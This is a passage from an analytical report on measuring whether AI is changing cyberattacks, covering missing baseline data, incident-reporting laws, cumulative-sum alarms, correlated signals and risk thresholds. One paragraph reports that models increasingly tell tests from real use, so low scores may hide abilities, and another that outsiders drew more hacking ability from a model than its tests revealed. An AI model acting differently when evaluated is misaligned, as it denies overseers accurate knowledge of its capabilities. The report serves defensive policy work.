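Analysts can't tell whether a capability is novel without a record of what attacks used to require. RAND's exploit records cover one stage of an attack, come from one group and end in 2016. Aguirre and colleagues measured speed gains among volunteers solving set challenges. The trial with unaided experts that could supply a better baseline has not taken place.

Better data probably exist. Penetration-testing firms have old time sheets, and police have seized criminals' messages and payment records. The ransomware gang Conti paid regular salaries, according to its internal chats, which were leaked in 2022. Testing firms owe their clients confidentiality, and police may need their material for a prosecution, but both could still publish medians, such as the hours testers needed to get from a first foothold to administrators' rights on networks of a given size.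 Testers work with permission and often don't have to hide, so their hours would be only a rough guide to how long a criminal would take.

This gap is the most urgent because evidence of how long this work took without AI is disappearing. Almost all the experienced testers in Yu and colleagues' survey had used AI for their work within the past year, and firms may delete old client files. A provider's logs from 2026 should still exist in 2028, but by then it may be too late to measure this baseline.

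Gekker and colleagues propose a structured dataset of past operations. For each operation, researchers would record the capabilities used, the target, the attackers' aims and constraints, the defences, the geopolitical context and the outcome. This information is now scattered across incident reports, academic case studies and intelligence products that describe attacks inconsistently. A common format would let analysts find attacks on similar targets with similar defences and check whether weaker groups had begun to succeed.

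For that purpose the dataset would also need to record the attackers' working hours and the steps that AI carried out. It would be biased towards famous successes, which are much better documented than failures. It would still cost much less than a new trial, and it would help with several of the other gaps. The leaders and experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among their priorities for AI security.

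### What agencies and AI developers keep secret

An attack that looks unprecedented in 2026 may be something an intelligence agency did ten years ago. If so, AI has spread an existing capability rather than created one. Outsiders can't check this, because agencies protect their sources and don't want to reveal their own methods. Gekker and colleagues note that even when the US government knows who carried out a major operation, it finds it harder to give the public credible proof.

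Agencies won't publish their files, but a panel of experts with security clearance could examine a public case and report whether they knew of an earlier operation like it. Even a "no" would reveal something about what an agency knows, so several allied countries might prefer to answer jointly. This gap matters less than the earlier ones because it bears mainly on novel capability. Knowing about elite agencies' secret operations would help little in judging whether a criminal gang has become faster or has gained skills it lacked.

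Unpublished tests make it hard to know when a model first had an ability. If an internal model built a certain kind of exploit in January and its developer published nothing until a release in June, defenders lost five months of warning. Selective publication can also distort a trend, for example if a company reports only the tests that make its model look impressive to customers.

Developers could publish a useful report without releasing their test tasks, which would end up in later models' training data, or the full record of a successful attack, which could teach someone to repeat it. The report could give the score, the number of attempts, the budget, whether safeguards were on and how people did on the same tasks. Aguirre and colleagues want policymakers to require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as voluntary,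 although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

Government testers should see the full test records as well as the scores. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a low score may not mean a model lacks the ability. Even complete results would show only what attackers could do with a model, so this gap ranks fifth.

### Open-weight models and missing dates

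When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, or a state trains its own model, no AI provider has logs to share. The remaining evidence is on the attacker's computers, with the victim and sometimes with a company that rents out computing power. Without that evidence, a fall in misuse of closed models could mean that attackers have stopped using AI or that they have switched to open-weight or private models.

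Investigators could estimate how much attack activity the providers' logs miss by recording which model each recovered attack server used. If 25 out of 40 servers used open-weight models, the share would be 63% (95% confidence interval roughly 47% to 77%). The sample would overrepresent careless attackers. Hosting companies could also report how many accounts they suspend. Monitoring what people run on their own machines would be a serious intrusion, and a competent attacker could avoid it. Knowing which model an attacker used doesn't show whether the attack was new, so these data would mainly help analysts judge how far to trust the providers' logs.

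Exploitation dates rank last because every rival explanation could also account for a shorter time to exploit, but this gap may be the easiest to narrow. Most of the dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found were only the dates when a catalogue listed the flaw. Investigators often have better dates in their case files, but they have no common format for publishing them, and a vendor may not want customers to know how long attackers had been using a flaw.

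A machine-readable timeline would store each event in a vulnerability's life separately, with its date and source. The entry for the freight company's gateway might look like this:

| Day | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patch released | Vendor |
| 12 | Exploit code published | Researcher |
| 22 or earlier | First exploitation | Incident investigator |
| 30 | Added to a catalogue | CISA |

Software could then calculate any version of the time to exploit from the same record, and "or earlier" would remind users that an earlier attack may have gone unnoticed. RadioCSIRT's *Vulnerability-Lookup*, a public website, already offers part of this. It combines several catalogues of exploited flaws, including those of CISA, ENISA and Shadowserver, and labels published demonstrations and observed attacks differently. Using those labels consistently would prevent the error that once made thousands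 of published exploits look like attacks.

### What reporting laws require

Governments can make organisations hand over some of these data. The most important laws for this are the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 Directive on network security, and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| | Cyber Resilience Act | NIS2 | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of hardware and software | Operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health | Operators of critical infrastructure |
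| What they report | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Significant incidents | Qualifying incidents and ransom payments |
| First deadline | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for ransom payments |
| Status | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 | Deadline for national laws passed in October 2024 | Final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
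| Question about AI | None in the September list of fields | None among the directive's required contents | Unknown, as the final text is not public |

The Cyber Resilience Act does little to reveal AI use. Mayoral-Vilches found that its text mentions artificial intelligence only in references to the EU's AI Act. The list of reporting fields that ENISA (2026) published on 5 September has no entry for AI or for the date of first exploitation. A manufacturer could mention AI in its description of how the exploit works, or in the 100 characters allowed for describing the attacker. The list may have changed since, because ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes an upgrade on 4 November and a revision of the documentation.

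Two of the fields manufacturers have to fill in would still be useful: the date they became aware of the exploited flaw and, in the final report, the date a fix or other remedy became available. ENISA could fill many of the gaps in public patch records by publishing the second date. But the reports go to ENISA and national response teams, and ENISA's first report on trends isn't due until September 2028. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide, ENISA adds a reported flaw to the EU's public database once a remedy exists and the manufacturer agrees.

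Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that develops security agents, argues more broadly that the Act relies on exploitation being rare and noticeable, while automated attacks could leave evidence of it either everywhere or nowhere. The first possibility is a fairly weak objection, since a manufacturer files one notification for an exploited flaw however many attacks there are. The second is more serious, because a manufacturer can't report an attack that nobody has detected.

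NIS2 collects incident reports from the affected operators themselves. An operator's first warning must state whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report covering the likely threat or root cause is due within a month after that. The directive sets minimum requirements, so a national government could add a question about AI. National authorities also send ENISA anonymised summaries every three months, which would be convenient for compiling the answers into European statistics.

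CIRCIA could produce the most useful data of the three. The 2022 act calls for reports that describe the flaws exploited, the attackers' techniques and the victim's defences. Analysts need the information on defences to judge whether attackers have begun to breach well-protected targets. The proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline to finalise the rule and sent it to the White House a year later. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, lists the overlap with other reporting rules and the burden on companies among the issues still in dispute.

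For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a new form with questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, partly using terms from the ATT&CK catalogue. None of the changes Mascellino describes concerns AI. ATT&CK had no category for AI-run orchestration when Anthropic's researchers used it, so a form that relies on its terms may not capture this feature, which the researchers thought mattered most.

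Asking victims whether the attacker used AI would improve all three systems with little extra effort. Victims could choose between "we observed AI use", "we infer it", "we looked and found none" and "we did not look", and name any steps of the attack that involved AI. The last two answers need to be separate so that a victim that never investigated isn't counted as evidence that attackers had not used AI.

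### Objections to sharing

Victims worry that a confidential report will reach customers, insurers or a court. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* describes complaints that the proposed CIRCIA rule would collect sensitive information from victims and flood CISA with minor incidents. Mascellino notes that CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure. That answers the first complaint, but outside researchers would get no data from those reports unless CISA publishes totals. If a total is so small that readers could guess the victim, CISA could combine several months or states. The second complaint is reasonable, since staff have to read the reports, but calculating a success rate also requires data on minor and failed attacks. A random survey would supply that data without making 300,000 organisations report every such attack.

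Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing AI logs. Legitimate security testers make requests that look like attacks, so a provider that passed on every suspicious conversation would expose many innocent customers' conversations. Providers could share logs only from accounts they have already banned, and remove personal details first. Some bans will be mistaken, and an independent audit of a random sample of bans would show roughly how many.

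Publication can also help attackers. If investigators announce which marks reveal AI-written code, attackers will remove them, and details of an unpatched flaw could lead to more attacks. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a national response team may delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances. But investigators can usually publish statistics without such details. Reporting that AI wrote the exploit in, say, 12 of 80 investigated cases would help analysts a great deal while giving attackers almost no useful information, and investigators could share the clues only within a vetted group.

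AI developers are rivals, so an agreement about which customers to ban or which models to hold back could look like collusion under competition law. A US law from 2015 gives companies antitrust protection when they exchange technical information about cyber threats. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that associations of infrastructure operators want Congress to renew it for another ten years. The protection may not cover test results, which describe a company's product rather than an attack. Developers could avoid most of the legal risk by reporting separately to a government institute that publishes combined figures, because they would not need to agree on anything with one another.

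## How could the signals be combined into a warning?

Most signals from real attacks are monthly counts that go up and down by chance. Factories have long faced a similar problem, since a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment produces measurements that each look normal. One standard solution is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over the expected level until the total passes a set threshold.

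### Adding up small excesses

The rule is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − μ − k)

Here x(t) is the count for month t, and μ is the expected count if nothing has changed. Subtracting the allowance k each month keeps ordinary variation from building up. The running total S(t) starts at zero and resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so a quiet year doesn't offset a later rise. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a limit, h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the rise the analyst wants to catch.

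An invented series of monthly zero-day counts has a mean of μ = 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. An analyst who wants to catch a rise of one standard deviation would set k to half of that, or 1.4. Each month then adds its count minus 9.4 to the running total, and the limit is h = 10.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
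| Zero-days | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 10 | 12 |
| S | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 10.6 |

The average rises from 8 in the first six months to about 11 in the next six. No single month is remarkable, since a count of 13 or more would occur about once every 16 months even at the old rate. But the sum passes 10 in month 12, and the rise probably began in month 7, because the sum was last zero in month 6.

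A higher h makes false alarms rarer but real ones later. The table converts Bourazas's values of h into zero-days and adds the average delay, calculated with an approximation from the same lecture notes:

| h | One false alarm about every | Average time to detect a rise from 8 to 11 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 50 months | 5 months |
| 8.1 | 100 months | 6 months |
| 9.9 | 200 months | 7 months |
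| 14.3 | 1,000 months | 10 months |

A simpler rule would raise a warning when a single month is more than three standard deviations from normal. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* shows that this rule takes an average of 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with about 10 for a typical cumulative sum. If a change may already have happened when monitoring begins, an analyst can also start S at h/2 instead of zero. This shortens the average delay from about 10 observations to six and makes false alarms only about 8% more frequent.

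These figures apply only if each month is independent of the last. If high months tend to follow one another, false alarms become much more common. Bourazas gives an example in which a moderate correlation between neighbouring observations shortens the gap between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Clustering has a similar effect. If zero-days always came in pairs, the rule with h = 9.9 would give a false alarm roughly every three years instead of every 17.

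The rule needs two more changes before it can detect an inflection. First, a single month's count of 22, like Google's for August 2026, would set off the alarm, although an inflection has to last. Capping each month's contribution at, say, 6 would require at least two high months. Second, many of these series were already rising. With a fixed μ, the alarm would eventually go off even if the old trend continued, so μ should be each month's forecast from that trend.

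Even then, better detection would set off the alarm just as surely as better attackers.

### Several alarms can have one cause

A shorter time to exploit, a higher zero-day count and more reports of AI use often rest on shared data, so they should not be treated as three independent pieces of evidence. Google owns Mandiant and uses Mandiant's investigations in its reports on attackers, and CERT-EU cites Mandiant's average in its argument. The Zero Day Clock, Rapid7 and Mosk all use CISA's catalogue. If Mandiant hired twice as many investigators, several of these series could change in the same year.

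In an invented example, three signals each have a 60% chance of appearing if an inflection has happened and a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signals are independent, seeing all three multiplies the odds of an inflection by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. An analyst who started with a 20% probability of an inflection would end with 87%.

Now add a 10% chance that a surge in detection makes all three appear, whether or not there has been an inflection:

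- P(all three | inflection) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6³ = 0.294
- P(all three | no inflection) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.107
- Likelihood ratio = 0.294 / 0.107 = 2.7

The analyst's probability rises only to 41%. A fourth signal of the same kind would lower the ratio slightly, to 2.1, because four simultaneous alarms look even more like a surge. Ruling out a surge would restore the ratio to 27. The analyst should therefore spend the next month checking how many investigations produced the figures, rather than looking for another series that depends on those investigations.

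A productivity gain can also act as a shared cause, and checking for better detection does nothing to rule it out.

Dependence between quantities is hard to model in full because the number of pairs that might be correlated grows quickly. Five quantities have ten such pairs, and ten have 45, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Most current risk models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at others.

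A practical alternative is to group signals by data source and count only the strongest in each group. Laboratory tests and trials would form one group, counts that depend on detection a second, and detailed investigations with recovered logs a third. More investigators at Mandiant could raise detection counts but can't raise a model's score at AISI, so agreement between the first two groups would be much stronger evidence than agreement between two catalogues that both depend on detection.

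### From benchmark scores to expected attacks

Combining a laboratory result with field data also requires some estimate of what the result means for real attacks. The most detailed public attempt comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and calculated the expected yearly loss from each:

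expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

For ransomware against small companies, their estimate without AI is that 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, and each success causes about $0.8 million of damage, which adds up to roughly $102 million a year. The 6.4% is a product of estimates for the steps in the attack, such as getting in and moving through the network.

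Murray and colleagues next took tasks of increasing difficulty from two hacking benchmarks. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes. The researchers asked experts to estimate each quantity in the formula if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty. They then drew values at random from the experts' ranges, many thousands of times, to produce a range for the total loss.

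To measure the change in the number of attacks, Murray and colleagues define:

volume uplift = (attempts per actor with AI × actors with AI) / (attempts per actor without AI × actors without AI)

For the same ransomware scenario, the most likely values with the AI of October 2025 were about 12 groups and 215 attempts each. That gives a volume uplift of roughly (215 × 12) / (200 × 10) = 1.3. For an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely values were about 18 groups and 250 attempts each, which gives an uplift of about 2.2. Both uplifts are rough, and using averages instead of the most likely values would make them higher.

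The ratio is more useful when split into the number of groups and the attacks per group. A volume uplift of 4 could mean that the same groups attack four times as often, which is a productivity gain, or that four times as many groups attack, which might be diffusion. In the ransomware scenario, most of the estimated growth comes from additional groups.

The AI of October 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates fell for espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies, partly because the estimators thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. Amateur phishing and small-scale data theft had the largest volume uplifts. No single factor explained the increases, and AI didn't consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would let attackers move on to larger, better-defended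 victims, which would be more relevant to an inflection than volume. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for infrastructure.

All of these results depend on expert judgement, because no dataset links a benchmark score to the number of real attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can at least draw on decades of incident data, which experts on biological weapons lack. But Murray and colleagues found little public data on the quantities they needed most, such as how often each step of an attack succeeds for a given type of attacker and defender.

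Most of the estimates also came from an AI model. Nine of the 43 human specialists approached gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five experts, supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, their probabilities were close, but the humans predicted much larger increases in total loss, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' 90% range for the yearly loss with AI ran from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, which easily includes the $102 million estimated without AI.

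Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the AI they assessed is now more than a year old. Their estimates also leave out new defences. The structure is still useful because it shows which quantities investigators should measure. However, it can't detect a wholly new kind of attack, because if nobody could carry out the attack without AI, the denominator of the volume-uplift ratio is zero and the ratio is undefined.

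### Criteria fixed in advance

Writing down what would count as a warning before seeing the data prevents an analyst from choosing a threshold that the data already cross. Stelling and colleagues recommend that AI developers do this with "if-then" pairs, in which a measured level of risk triggers a specified level of protection. They also recommend a safety margin, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and add that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a company weakens it.

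Developers' frameworks offer some starting points. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collected the thresholds published by January 2026, some of which may have changed since. Microsoft's thresholds include meaningful help for low-skilled people in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. Meta's include the automated takeover of a fully patched company network that requires a second login step. Magic, a smaller developer, is unusual in setting a numerical threshold, which is at least a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days.

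These thresholds describe what a model could do, so they need to be adapted to detect a change among attackers. The table marks which criteria have a published source and which are new proposals. The numbers are new, except for Magic's factor of ten.

| Criterion | Measurement | Rival explanation | What would refute it | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents let experts do what they otherwise can't | In a randomised trial, at least 50% of experts with agents break into defended networks within a week, and at most 5% of unaided experts do so within two months | The unaided experts were out of practice | Another unaided team succeeds with realistic extra time or money | New |
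| Low-skilled groups repeatedly use their own zero-days | Three unrelated groups do so in a year, and logs show how each found its flaw | They bought or stole the exploits, or had hidden skills | Evidence of a purchase, a leak or earlier exploit work | Adapted from Microsoft |
| Attackers breach hardened targets more often | The success rate per serious attempt on fully patched organisations triples for two quarters | Stolen passwords, or weaker defences than the records show | The rate rises just as much in attacks without AI | Adapted from Meta |
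| Tailored attacks reach victims that were never worth an expert's time | Agents breach 100 differently built networks in a month, adapting to each | The victims shared one flaw | The same exploit worked on most of them | New |
| Zero-days become much cheaper to find | An expert's cost per zero-day in the same product falls at least tenfold | Nobody had searched that product properly | The saving disappears in heavily searched software | Magic |

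The trial in the first row is the only one of these measurements designed to show a novel capability directly. The second would point to diffusion, and the third could point to either a novel capability or diffusion, depending on who the attackers were. A fall in cost is only supporting evidence unless it makes new targets practical to attack.

The rival explanation for low-skilled groups is serious. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that many criminals will never discover difficult flaws themselves but will use AI-enhanced services that adapt public exploits and guide them through an intrusion. Investigators can also misjudge skill. If ten skilled groups use zero-days in a year and investigators have a 20% chance of mistaking each for a novice, there is a 32% chance that they misjudge at least three. With a 5% error rate, the chance is about 1%. The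 criterion therefore requires logs and doesn't rely on a group's reputation.

A workable rule could have two levels. Meeting one laboratory criterion, or setting off one cumulative-sum alarm, would trigger a warning to prepare. Declaring an inflection would require meeting at least one of the first four criteria, supporting evidence from a different group of data, and a check that better detection doesn't explain the result. A trial result would also have to hold up when repeated on new networks, and a field result would have to last for at least two quarters.

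Nobody can fully validate such a rule beforehand. Jackson and colleagues argue in their workshop paper that comparing predictions with outcomes is the normal way to validate a risk model, but that waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of predicting it. Analysts could still run the cumulative-sum part of the rule on data from before 2023 and count how often it would have raised an alarm. Any such alarm would be false for this purpose, since AI agents couldn't yet have caused it.

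### The cost of being late and the cost of being wrong

The right amount of evidence depends on what the warning would lead people to do. Let F be the cost of acting when there has been no inflection, D the net harm avoided by acting when there has been one, and p the probability of an inflection. Acting is worthwhile on average when:

p > F / (F + D)

If emergency patching would waste $50 million in a false alarm but save $950 million in a real one, it is worth doing when the probability is above 5%. A measure that would waste $600 million or save $400 million needs a probability above 60%. The analyst whose three signals shared a cause, and who ended at 41%, should therefore take the first measure but not the second. Wrongly treating the signals as independent would have made both look justified. The same reasoning can set h. SAS's statistical software documentation lists economic cost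 as one of three main bases for designing a cumulative-sum rule.

A false alarm wastes money and can do other harm. Rushed patches can break working systems, and people who have prepared for two attacks that never came may ignore the third warning. Holding back an AI model in response also takes a tool away from defenders.

The main argument for acting on laboratory results is that it gives defenders more time. Suppose a closed model passes a decisive test in month 0, an open-weight model matches it in month 5, and attackers begin using that model in month 7. Defenders who start a six-month programme on the day of the test would finish in month 6, just before the attacks begin. If they instead waited for a cumulative-sum alarm, they would typically get it around month 14 and finish in month 20, 13 months after the attacks began. In practice the alarm would come later still, because the counts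 it relies on don't appear immediately.

Laboratory tests can also understate the danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which outsiders reportedly used better scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of a model than its pre-release tests had revealed. In such cases the warning would already be late, and waiting for field evidence as well would delay it further.

Some organisations have already acted on this kind of evidence. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recounts that Anthropic began Project Glasswing after reporting that its model had found thousands of zero-days by itself. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a June 2026 US directive that was reportedly a response to a class of cyber capability.

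The case against acting early on laboratory results is that they would set off many alarms. Leading models now pass a new hacking test every few months, but these tests often have no defenders or were chosen by the developer, and criminals may not adopt every new ability. Early action can also make it harder to tell whether it was needed. If defenders prepare and no wave of attacks follows, the warning may have been wrong or the preparation may have worked. Comparing organisations that prepared with similar ones that didn't would help to show which, although attackers might move from the first group to the second.

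The case for acting early is much stronger for defences such as patching and automatic isolation of infected machines. These reduce the harm from attackers who have only become faster, so most of the money is well spent even if nobody has gained a new capability.

Restricting a model is harder to justify. It is also harder to postpone, because withholding a closed model achieves very little by the time incident records show that attackers have an equivalent open-weight one. The decision therefore has to rest on laboratory evidence, and a trial with experts and novices on defended networks would be far better evidence than a benchmark score.
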